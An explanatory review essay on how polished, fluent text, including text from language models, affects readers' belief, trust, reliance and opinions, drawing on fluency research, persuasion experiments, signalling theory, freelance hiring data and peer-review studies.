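# How polished AI text affects readers' trust and opinions

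## What is meant by fluent text, trust and persuasion

Large language models are computer programs that write text on request; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their prose is usually grammatical, well ordered and even in tone, even when the content is wrong. Psychologists have long known that people treat a text's ease of reading as a sign that it is true. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied how far good prose by itself wins readers' trust and changes their opinions, but they do not always use the same words for the same things.

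Here is one false claim, written twice:

> the wall of china you can see it off the moon just with eyes, no telescope nothing, astronauts there they seen it

> The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Astronauts who have stood on the Moon have seen it.

Both versions make the same claims, and both are wrong. The wall is less than ten metres wide for most of its length, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away.

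### Polish, processing fluency and substance

The two versions differ in **polish**, the surface quality of a text: correct grammar, clear order, even tone and tidy format. Polish is a property of the text, so an editor could judge it without consulting readers.

**Processing fluency** is how easy a text feels to take in. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* compares it to the feeling of walking out of an exam. A candidate who found the exam easy concludes that it went well. That inference is right often enough for people to rely on it, but it is occasionally badly wrong.

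Most people will find the polished version of the wall claim easier to read, but wording is only one influence. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* separates perceptual fluency (how easily a reader recognises what is on the page) from conceptual fluency (how easily the reader works out what it means). A faint grey font reduces the first and jargon the second. The reader's own views probably matter too. *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media* proposes that information feels easier to process when it fits what a person already thinks, though it notes that direct tests are scarce. Someone who has believed the wall story since school may find even the clumsy version easy to read.

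A related property is being **conventional**, which means using the wording, structure and emotions that most readers expect of that kind of text, such as opening a condolence letter with sorrow at the news. Conventional text tends to be easy to read, but *The convergence paradox* points out that a person can find an entirely typical text hard to read and a completely unfamiliar one easy. Insurance policies are very typical prose, but few people find them easy to read.

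**Substance** is what a text offers apart from its form: accurate claims, relevant evidence and sound reasoning. The two wall passages are equally poor in substance. People use "fluent" in everyday speech to describe both a text and the experience of reading it, but editing a text to be more fluent doesn't guarantee that readers will find it easier. An experimenter can edit the text directly but has to ask readers, or measure their responses, to learn whether the edit made it feel easier to read.

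### Four outcomes that studies often run together

A teacher who reads the polished passage may *believe the statement*. She may come to *trust the source* and expect the same chatbot's next answer to be good too. She may *rely* on theLLM's sentence by copying it into a worksheet without checking it. And she may *change her opinion* on a matter of judgement, such as whether governments should spend more on old monuments.

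Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the field's standard definition of **trust**, an attitude that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose. **Reliance** is a behaviour, and they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." In their scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on.

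People can also rely on AI without trusting it much. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI but used it heavily. Their comments included "It's terrible at math" and, as a reason for using it anyway, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Measuring only their trust or only their use would not have shown this gap.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and distinguished between how much advice people accept and how well they tell good advice from bad. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without showing any ability to judge the advice. For the same reason, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, warns that a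 high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement. Researchers need to check whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

People's beliefs can also change without changing their political preferences. During the 2016 US election campaign, fact-checks of Donald Trump's statements changed what people believed about those statements, whether or not they supported him, but did not change their feelings towards him or their voting intentions. In one of the experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, voting intentions were largely independent of belief change. In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) reasonably objected that the researchers had matched every correction with a confirmation of something true that Trump had said, which may have kept people's opinion of him from falling.

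**Persuasion** is communication intended to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that it works through symbols, mostly language, and without coercion. Because the definition covers both attitudes and behaviour, a study has to specify which it measured. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, then recorded how much people supported each petition and whether they signed it. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, which is close to no relation. In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, the strategy built on facts about the issue was among the best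 at raising support but the worst at producing signatures.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing writing, adjusting it to give high probability to the token that came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this stage pre-training and its product a base model. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, so it favours true sentences only to the extent that they are more likely than false ones in the training text.

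A base model does not yet converse well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both models named the right president, but the further training changed the form of the answer.

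Part of that later training is **preference training**, which adjusts a model to produce the answers people prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people choose the better of two outputs and a second language model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method rewards accuracy only as far as the people choosing notice errors and care about them. Developers can also reward correct answers in mathematics and computer code, which have a standard of correctness to train against, but an argument about immigration policy has no such standard.

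Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. He compares answers to the same question from two versions of one model, with and without preference training. The information is similar, but the preference-trained version adds structure, formatting and length.

### Three senses of "without understanding"

A common complaint about AI prose is that it comes "without understanding". The phrase can refer to three different parties.

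A model that produces fluent text may not understand what it writes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether models understand what they write, and even about what such understanding would mean. An experimenter can measure how a text affects readers without settling this question.

Trust can mean trust in the person who publishes the text. Professional-sounding prose used to take knowledge or at least effort, so readers could infer something about the writer from it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models have broken this link, because anyone can now produce such prose easily, whatever they know. It calls the result the "Fluency Trap", in which readers keep trusting fluent text as though it were still hard to produce. Experts face a version of the same problem. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* is a commentary on scientists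 who replace their own thinking with a model's output and then put their names to it.

It can also refer to the reader, who may feel informed without being so. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) defines an illusion of understanding as a belief about one's own understanding that differs from one's actual understanding. It notes that good explanations also carry this risk, so accuracy doesn't protect readers from it. In the classic demonstration, researchers ask people how a familiar device works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a toilet, which people are sure they understand until they have to explain it. The essay suggests that easily available AI answers will probably make this worse, because people tend to count what they can easily look up as something they already know.

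There is limited evidence that AI text in particular makes readers think they understand more than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but then predicted its decisions poorly. This experiment tests for the illusion because it compares perceived understanding with performance. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of public health, interviewees feared that tidy, list-like answers would seem more complete than they were. This concern is plausible, but the interviews did not measure the effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding AI-written explanations to a diagram of an AI system's decision raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. The higher ratings could reflect either real learning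 or an illusion of it.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with an AI instructed to persuade them or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in age, politics and openness to persuasion, so a later difference between the groups' ratings is evidence of the conversation's effect.

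That gap is the **persuasive effect**, calculated in percentage points as average agreement among people who got the persuasive text or conversation minus average agreement in the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 60, the effect is 10 points. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 11.76 points. The average doesn't show how many people shifted or how far. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone shifted a little or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other.

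Points on an agreement scale also differ from percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. In the petition study, a rise of 19.7 percentage points in signing means that about 20 more people in every hundred signed. A percentage increase can also sound much larger than the same difference expressed in points. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.94 points.

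Every such figure is an estimate from a sample, so researchers give a 95% confidence interval around it. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The interval shows which values are compatible with the data. Giving the AI personal information about each participant added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, though it is less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

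Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) show the opposite case in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and told them that an AI had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about the author. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human-expert label, with an interval from a 2.89-point disadvantage to a 0.80-point advantage. The interval includes zero, so the experiment did not detect a difference, but it did not rule one out either, since a two-point disadvantage would fit the data.

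In the same experiment, support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points after people read a message. There was no control group that read no message, so some of the rise could come from being asked twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The comparison between labels avoids this problem because these effects would apply to all three groups.

### Three claims about polish

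The boldest claim is that polished writing persuades readers regardless of its substance. A proper test needs clumsy and polished versions of both a well-supported argument and an empty one. If the claim is right, the polished versions will change readers' opinions more than the clumsy ones, and the polished empty argument will be about as persuasive as the polished well-supported one.

A more modest claim is that *polish adds to persuasion*. On this view, an argument is more persuasive when it is polished than when it is clumsily written, but a good argument is still more persuasive than an empty one. Polish would then be one of several advantages, and perhaps a small one.

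The third claim, that *polish hides errors*, is true if readers miss more mistakes in polished text than in clumsy text. It could be true even if nobody's opinion changed, since a reader who believes the wall story may have no opinion that depends on it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* reports a related result. When readers had no other signals to go on, fluent false text received an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers evidently failed to tell the two apart. Testing whether polish was the reason would require a clumsy version of the same falsehoods.

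All three claims face a rival explanation, that AI text persuades mainly because it contains so many claims. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes, it is difficult to write texts that differ only in persuasiveness. Preference training adds to the difficulty because it tends to make prose tidier and answers longer at the same time, and longer answers have room for more claims.

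## Why readers take good prose as a sign of truth

Psychologists usually explain why easy text seems true with the attribution account, which has four steps. Suppose a woman reads on a quiz card that Osorno is in Chile. The sentence is easy to take in, perhaps because she has seen it before or because the print is dark and sharp. She faintly feels that ease. She doesn't know where the feeling came from, and because she is thinking about the sentence, she takes the feeling as a response to what it says. If she knows nothing about Osorno, she has little else to go on when she judges whether the sentence is true, so she leans towards "true".

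The reader mistakes the ease of reading a claim for evidence that it is true. Sharp print makes a statement about the geography of Chile easier to read, but no more likely to be true. Experimenters can test this account because, if it is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even if it has nothing to do with the subject. The effect should also shrink when the reader already knows whether the statement is true or realises what made it easy to read.

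Psychologists disagree about why people take ease of processing as a sign of truth rather than glibness. Some think people hold rough theories about their own minds, for example that a claim feels familiar because others have told it to them. Others think people have learned from experience that easy statements are more often true. If the link is learned, new experience should be able to undo it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate ease with falsehood, then had them judge new statements. The training could reverse the link, but this was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

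### Repetition, colour, rhyme and long words

The oldest evidence concerns repetition. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate how confident they were that each of 60 statements was true. All the statements sounded plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. One said that in Malaya, the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too (quoted in Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011). Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed level. The increase occurred for both true and false statements.

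People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This fits the attribution account, in which readers take ease of reading as a sign of truth, but repetition does more than make a claim easier to read. A student who half remembers a claim from two weeks ago may think she read it in a newspaper, and rate it higher because of that mistaken memory rather than a feeling of ease.

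In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed each statement once and varied only its colour, to keep memory from influencing the judgments. According to a summary of the paper, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. On a white screen, some statements appeared in easy-to-read blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones slightly more often.

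Researchers have tested other influences besides legibility. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list handwriting, typefaces, the clarity of a sound recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the things that make information easier or harder to process. Newman and colleagues (2014) found that people thought a claim was more truthful when its source had an easily pronounced name.

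Rhyme is closer to a property of prose than any of these, and it can make a claim seem more accurate. Familiar sayings are a poor test of this effect because people may trust a saying for its reputation. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) note that American students rate the saying "opposites attract" as more accurate than a new sentence making the same claim, although research on attraction and the saying "birds of a feather flock together" both contradict it. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) therefore used sayings that were new to their participants. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they took 30 rhyming aphorisms and replaced the last word of each with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" ended in "riches". Participants judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of human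 behaviour. The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned them to separate what an aphorism claimed from how it sounded.

The Stanford Daily's *Eloquence or elitism?* reports a finding by Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist then at Princeton, that most undergraduates admit to making their writing more complex on purpose. His *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) tested whether this makes writers seem more intelligent. According to The Last Psychiatrist's *Who Are Academics Writing For?* (2006), Oppenheimer took writing samples such as applications to graduate school, replaced their words with longer synonyms, and asked 71 students how intelligent the writers were. The more complex the language was, the less intelligent the students thought the writer was.

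The result fits the attribution account, since long words are hard to process and readers blamed the difficulty on the author. But a longer synonym seldom means quite the same thing, so some readers may have marked writers down for using words wrongly. Either way, the study is a reason not to treat grand prose as polished prose. Students who use long words to sound clever make their prose harder to read, and readers in this test judged them less favorably for it.

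### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the best estimate of how much repetition makes a statement seem true. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) measured this effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second, and repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.

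Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, which inflates a simple average. Correcting for this lowered the estimated effect from 0.57 to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The corrected effect is modest but well established. It means, roughly, that a repeated statement picked at random would get a higher truth rating than a new one 60% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect.

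Colour contrast has a much smaller effect than repetition. The effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was about 0.13, which by the same calculation means 54% instead of 50%, and a later experiment found an effect of similar size. Far fewer studies have tested rhyme and word choice, so any estimate of their effects would be unreliable. Repetition therefore has the strongest evidence of any source of ease, but it is also the least like good writing, because readers don't remember having heard a polished sentence before, even if they find it easy to read the first time.

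The results for repetition may also mix several processes. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used response times to separate them. Its statistical model assumes that people gather evidence gradually until they have enough to answer, so it can distinguish starting out leaning towards "true" from gathering evidence for "true" more quickly. Participants read repeated questions faster, as the first step of the attribution account requires. They also leaned towards "true" from the start, and when the model included reading time, they gathered evidence for "true" faster. Easier reading accounted for only part of the effect.

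Repetition makes statements more believable, and the effect is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when every statement is repeated. This suggests that people respond to how easy a statement feels compared with the statements around it. If polish works the same way, a polished text should gain the most trust when it appears among clumsy ones, and this advantage should shrink as AI makes good prose common. This prediction is an inference from trivia experiments.

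### What weakens the effect

Knowledge protects people less than one would expect. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed participants false statements such as "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots". Repetition made these seem truer even to people who could correctly name the skirt when asked. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), which re-examines that research, describes Fazio and colleagues' model as one in which ease dominates. On that model, people consult what they know only when ease doesn't already give them an answer, so someone who knows what a kilt is may never use that knowledge.

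General warnings have had mixed results. The caution about rhyme reduced its effect. But when experimenters in 1979 told participants that repeated statements were no more likely to be true than new ones, the participants still believed the repeated ones more. The difference may be that readers who look for a rhyme can hear it and discount it, but can't easily tell where a feeling of familiarity came from.

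Specific information about truth works better. Ye and colleagues compared different kinds of cue, using estimates corrected in the same way:

| What participants learned about the statements | Effect of repetition on belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Statements from this source are true | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| Statements from this source are false | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
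| Feedback after the first session that the statement was false | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |
| A "false" label on the statement | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |

A negative number means that people believed a repeated statement less than a new one. After feedback, a familiar falsehood became easier to reject, presumably because people remembered the correction along with the claim. Plain labels did not reliably reduce the effect, but that row rests on only five results, and its wide interval includes both a useful reduction and none. The rows about sources are more relevant to the attribution account. Repetition raised belief when people thought the source was reliable and probably lowered it when they thought the source was unreliable, so people do not automatically judge a statement by how easy it is to process when they have better information.

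There is little evidence that some people are consistently more susceptible to the effect than others. Its test–retest stability is very low, so a person who shows a large effect in one session may show a small one in the next. This makes it hard to identify readers who need special protection.

### From trivia to arguments

Most of these experiments use single statements about obscure facts, such as "Osorno is in Chile", that participants have no reason to care about. A newspaper column on pensions, by contrast, gives readers arguments to weigh, and they may have a stake in the issue.

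The standard theory of how people respond to arguments is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person thinks about the arguments and is persuaded if they are good. On the peripheral route, she relies on cues that are easier to assess, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of points. People are more likely to take the central route when the subject affects them and they have the time and knowledge to think about it.

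Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had students listen to a case for requiring an examination before graduation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and were attributed to either a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. Students who thought the examination might start the next year, and so apply to them, were swayed mainly by the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it would start in ten years were swayed more by the source.

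Polish looks like a peripheral cue, one that a reader in a hurry can use to judge a text. But it can also act on the central route, because clear prose makes an argument easier to follow. That should help a strong argument and hurt a weak one, since an attentive reader can spot gaps in the reasoning more easily when the prose is clear. The boldest claim about polish, that it persuades regardless of substance, is therefore most plausible for readers who aren't paying much attention. For attentive readers, the theory gives no reason to expect polish to help an empty argument as much as a good one.

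For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2022) had papers by doctoral students in economics language-edited. Thirty economists each judged five papers in the original version and five different papers in the edited version. They spent less than eight minutes on each paper, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024), which notes that editors and conference organisers often work at that speed too.

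Writing experts scored the edited versions 1.22 points higher for writing on an 11-point scale, or 0.6 of a standard deviation. The economists' ratings of overall quality rose by only 0.4 points, or 0.2 of a standard deviation, according to the 2022 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022). The economists were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference. The effects were largest for papers that were badly written to begin with.

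This study is better evidence about polish than any trivia experiment, because the language changed while the research stayed the same, and the judges were experts doing something close to their ordinary work. It supports the modest claim that polish makes writing more persuasive, but it cannot show that the economists were fooled. They may have given papers credit for their style, or the editing may have helped them see merit they would have missed in eight minutes with the original. Editing papers with known errors just as carefully would help to distinguish between these explanations.

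### The case for trusting good prose

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated claims more strongly can be a useful habit, even though it sometimes misleads people. If a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes, a person who raises her belief in what it repeats will end up with more accurate beliefs, because a mistake is less likely to come up twice than a fact is. In the model, the habit looks like a sensible adaptation to an environment where most information is good.

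A similar argument applies to polish, which used to take knowledge or effort to produce. Readers could treat it as evidence of the writer's competence, as employers treat a degree as evidence of ability. The economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out the conditions for this. A signal separates good candidates from bad ones if it is so much easier for the good ones to produce that only they find it worthwhile. If everyone can produce the signal without effort, it no longer separates them.

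Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should infer. It says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

> odds that the writer is competent, given polish = prior odds × (share of competent writers who produce polished text ÷ share of incompetent writers who do)

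Take 100 competent and 100 incompetent writers, so that the prior odds are even. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competent writers who produce polished text | 80 | 95 |
| Incompetent writers who produce polished text | 20 | 90 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.0 | 1.06 |
| Chance that the writer of a polished text is competent | 80% | 51% |

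Before AI, 100 of the 200 writers produce polished text and 80 of those 100 are competent, so a reader who sees polished text should be 80% confident that its writer is competent. With AI, 185 writers produce polished text and 95 of them are competent, or 51%, so polish should now barely change her estimate of a writer's competence. If she stays 80% confident, she is 29 percentage points too confident and expects about 148 of the 185 to be competent, rather than 95.

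How far a reader errs by still treating polish as a sign of competence depends on what else she knows. Suppose she reads a text in a journal where 90% of the writers are competent. Polish would once have raised her confidence in the writer to about 97%. Now that polish is no longer informative, her confidence should stay at about 90%, so the old rule makes her only 7 points too confident. The error is much larger when she doesn't know the writer and has only the prose to judge by.

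This argument about effort is separate from the attribution account, although people often confuse the two. Colour contrast takes a writer no effort and was never evidence of competence, yet it slightly affected judgements. An employer who reasons that a careful letter must have taken time may be making a conscious and sensible inference. The difference matters because someone who believes that careful letters take time can revise that belief on learning that they no longer do, while a feeling may be slower to change.

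### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, had unusually good data on whether readers revise how they judge prose. They studied Freelancer.com, a website where people advertise small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample included about 61,000 coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024 and 2.7 million applications. The platform recorded clicks, so they could estimate how long each worker spent reading the advertisement and writing the proposal.

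They used a language model to score each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job's details and understood its goal. The other four were general, including clear English and a professional tone. The total ran from 0 to 18, with tailoring counting double. A proposal that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one scored zero for tailoring.

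Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. A proposal one standard deviation better on this score improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. The same worker's proposals scored higher when she spent longer on them, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half on reading and writing combined, but even that was enough to tell workers apart because many didn't make the effort.

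Writing a proposal became easier in April 2023, when the platform gave paying members a tool that generated one with a click. Proposals from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on the tool's proposals had lower scores, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Among workers who got the job, a higher-scoring proposal no longer predicted a better result.

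Employers came to place less value on better proposals. The amount they valued a one standard deviation improvement at fell from $26 to $15. Before ChatGPT's release, a score three points higher on the 18-point scale went with a 30% to 40% higher chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink soon after the release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool. So employers, unlike the reader in the Bayes example, did not keep the old rule. But they may not have dropped it completely, since they were still paying something for better proposals after these had stopped predicting good work.

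This case is more about signals in general than about polish. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for workers who tailored their letters, but Galdin and Silbert could not detect any willingness to pay for the general criteria, which included clean grammar and professional tone. Employers evidently understood that a worker could send the same polished letter to a hundred of them, so polish was weak evidence of interest in a particular job. Galdin and Silbert also acknowledge evidence against the signalling explanation from Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who studied a similar setting. Good writing may have helped in some markets because it made a worker's abilities easier to see, in which case AI assistance could help employers too.

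The most widely quoted figures from *Making Talk Cheap* come from a simulation in which, without written proposals, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data before ChatGPT, then removed proposals entirely, which left employers to judge by price, reputation and country. In the real market, employers still received proposals and gave them some weight, so the figures are the model's estimate of the effect of losing proposals as a signal completely.

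### Writing and merit in scientific papers

Scientific reviewing is a harder test because reviewers are supposed to judge the research and have the expertise to do it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether an author had used a language model. They also used sentence and word length to measure how complex the writing was, and checked whether papers from 2023 onwards had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

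More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research.

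That reading is plausible, but the study is observational, and its AI detection will miss authors who edit the output heavily. Those authors may also be more careful, which would leave a weaker group among the papers it does detect. Complexity is also close to the opposite of ease. Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used long words, while before AI, complex papers did better in peer review. Both findings can be right, because Oppenheimer changed the words and kept the content, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers by different people. Scientists with more to report may write longer sentences.

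If reviewers reward elaborate prose less than they used to, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. To find out which, Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, compared 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 with 81,850 machine-written reviews of papers from the same years. The machine reviews were all generated in early 2025 by one family of language models with one prompt, so their standard was the same for papers from every year. A change in the papers that made elaborate words a worse guide to quality should therefore show up in the machine's scores too, whereas a shift in the human scores alone would probably mean that the reviewers had changed.

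Zheng measured how often abstracts used long words that were not technical terms. At first, an abstract one standard deviation higher on this measure got a human score 0.142 standard deviations higher, with other features of the text held equal. By the end, the difference was −0.015, or practically zero. For machine scores, it barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Over the same years, such words became much more common in abstracts. Reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary as it became easier to produce, which is the right response under Bayes' rule.

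One weakness of the method is that it assumes changes in the papers would push human and machine scores in the same direction, even though the machine was given later versions of many papers. When Zheng ran the same analysis on forty random lists of words, the differences centred on zero, which makes an accident of the method less likely. He also found that reviewers still gave higher scores to abstracts with more varied sentence lengths, which never affected the machine's scores, so reviewers had not stopped caring about style in general.

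Broader surveys suggest that AI has had milder effects on scientific prose. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good". But most longer trends in vocabulary, topics and structure continued. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a mark of lower quality. Neither result contradicts the claim that polish has become a worse guide to merit, since that requires only that weak research look as good as strong research, even if good research with AI-assisted prose is common.

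Both the freelance market and the ICLR reviews suggest that readers adapt within a few years, and sometimes within months. But readers in both settings are well placed to learn. An employer finds out whether the website works, and a reviewer reads many submissions side by side and discusses them with colleagues. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong, and so have no reason to change how they read.

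### Asking authors to explain themselves

If writing no longer shows that an author understands her subject, readers can ask for other evidence. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The concern goes beyond polished prose. The proofs may be correct and the paper valuable, yet the author could be unable to answer a basic question about it from the audience.

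STOC requires each submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and give the talk in person, though AI may help with slides and editing. Production quality doesn't count. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The conference also publishes submissions with their authors' names and limits each author to five. Even with that limit, STOC lists 1,665 papers for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

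In Spence's terms, the committee has replaced a signal that no longer takes effort with one that still takes less effort for people who understand their work. An author who found the proof herself can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who didn't must first learn the material. If she learns it well enough to explain it, the requirement has achieved its purpose. But reviewers can't question a recording, so an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote for her, and a fluent speaker might then impress reviewers as fluent prose used to. A live conversation would be harder to fake but impractical for 1,665 papers. Decisions are due in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the videos work, and the committee describes the rules as experiments.

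STOC still places "substantial weight on the quality of exposition," according to its *Call for Papers*, and its committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. Reviewers have limited time, and a clear paper is easier to check, even if an AI wrote it.

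## Why language models write polished prose, and whether they understand it

Readers used to be able to infer something about a writer's care or knowledge from polished prose. A language model writes polished prose on any subject, whether or not its answer is right. Both stages of training contribute to this, and the second also affects whether the model's answers reflect what it has learned.

### Typical continuations

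Pre-training rewards likely continuations, so it makes a model good at typical wording. For example, people misspell "definitely" in a dozen ways, but each misspelling is rarer than the correct form. A model that picks likely tokens will therefore spell the word better than many of the people it learned from. For the same reason, it favours standard grammar and stock phrases. But if enough web pages say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the likely continuation will be false, even though its English is correct.

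A base model also matches the text it is continuing, so the opening of a careless forum post tends to get a careless continuation. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the familiar AI style comes from later training. They gave base models and their further-trained versions the same human-written openings from news articles, fiction, college essays and other text. They kept only continuations close in length to the human originals and ran AI-text detectors on them. Pangram, the most accurate detector they tried, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the further-trained models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

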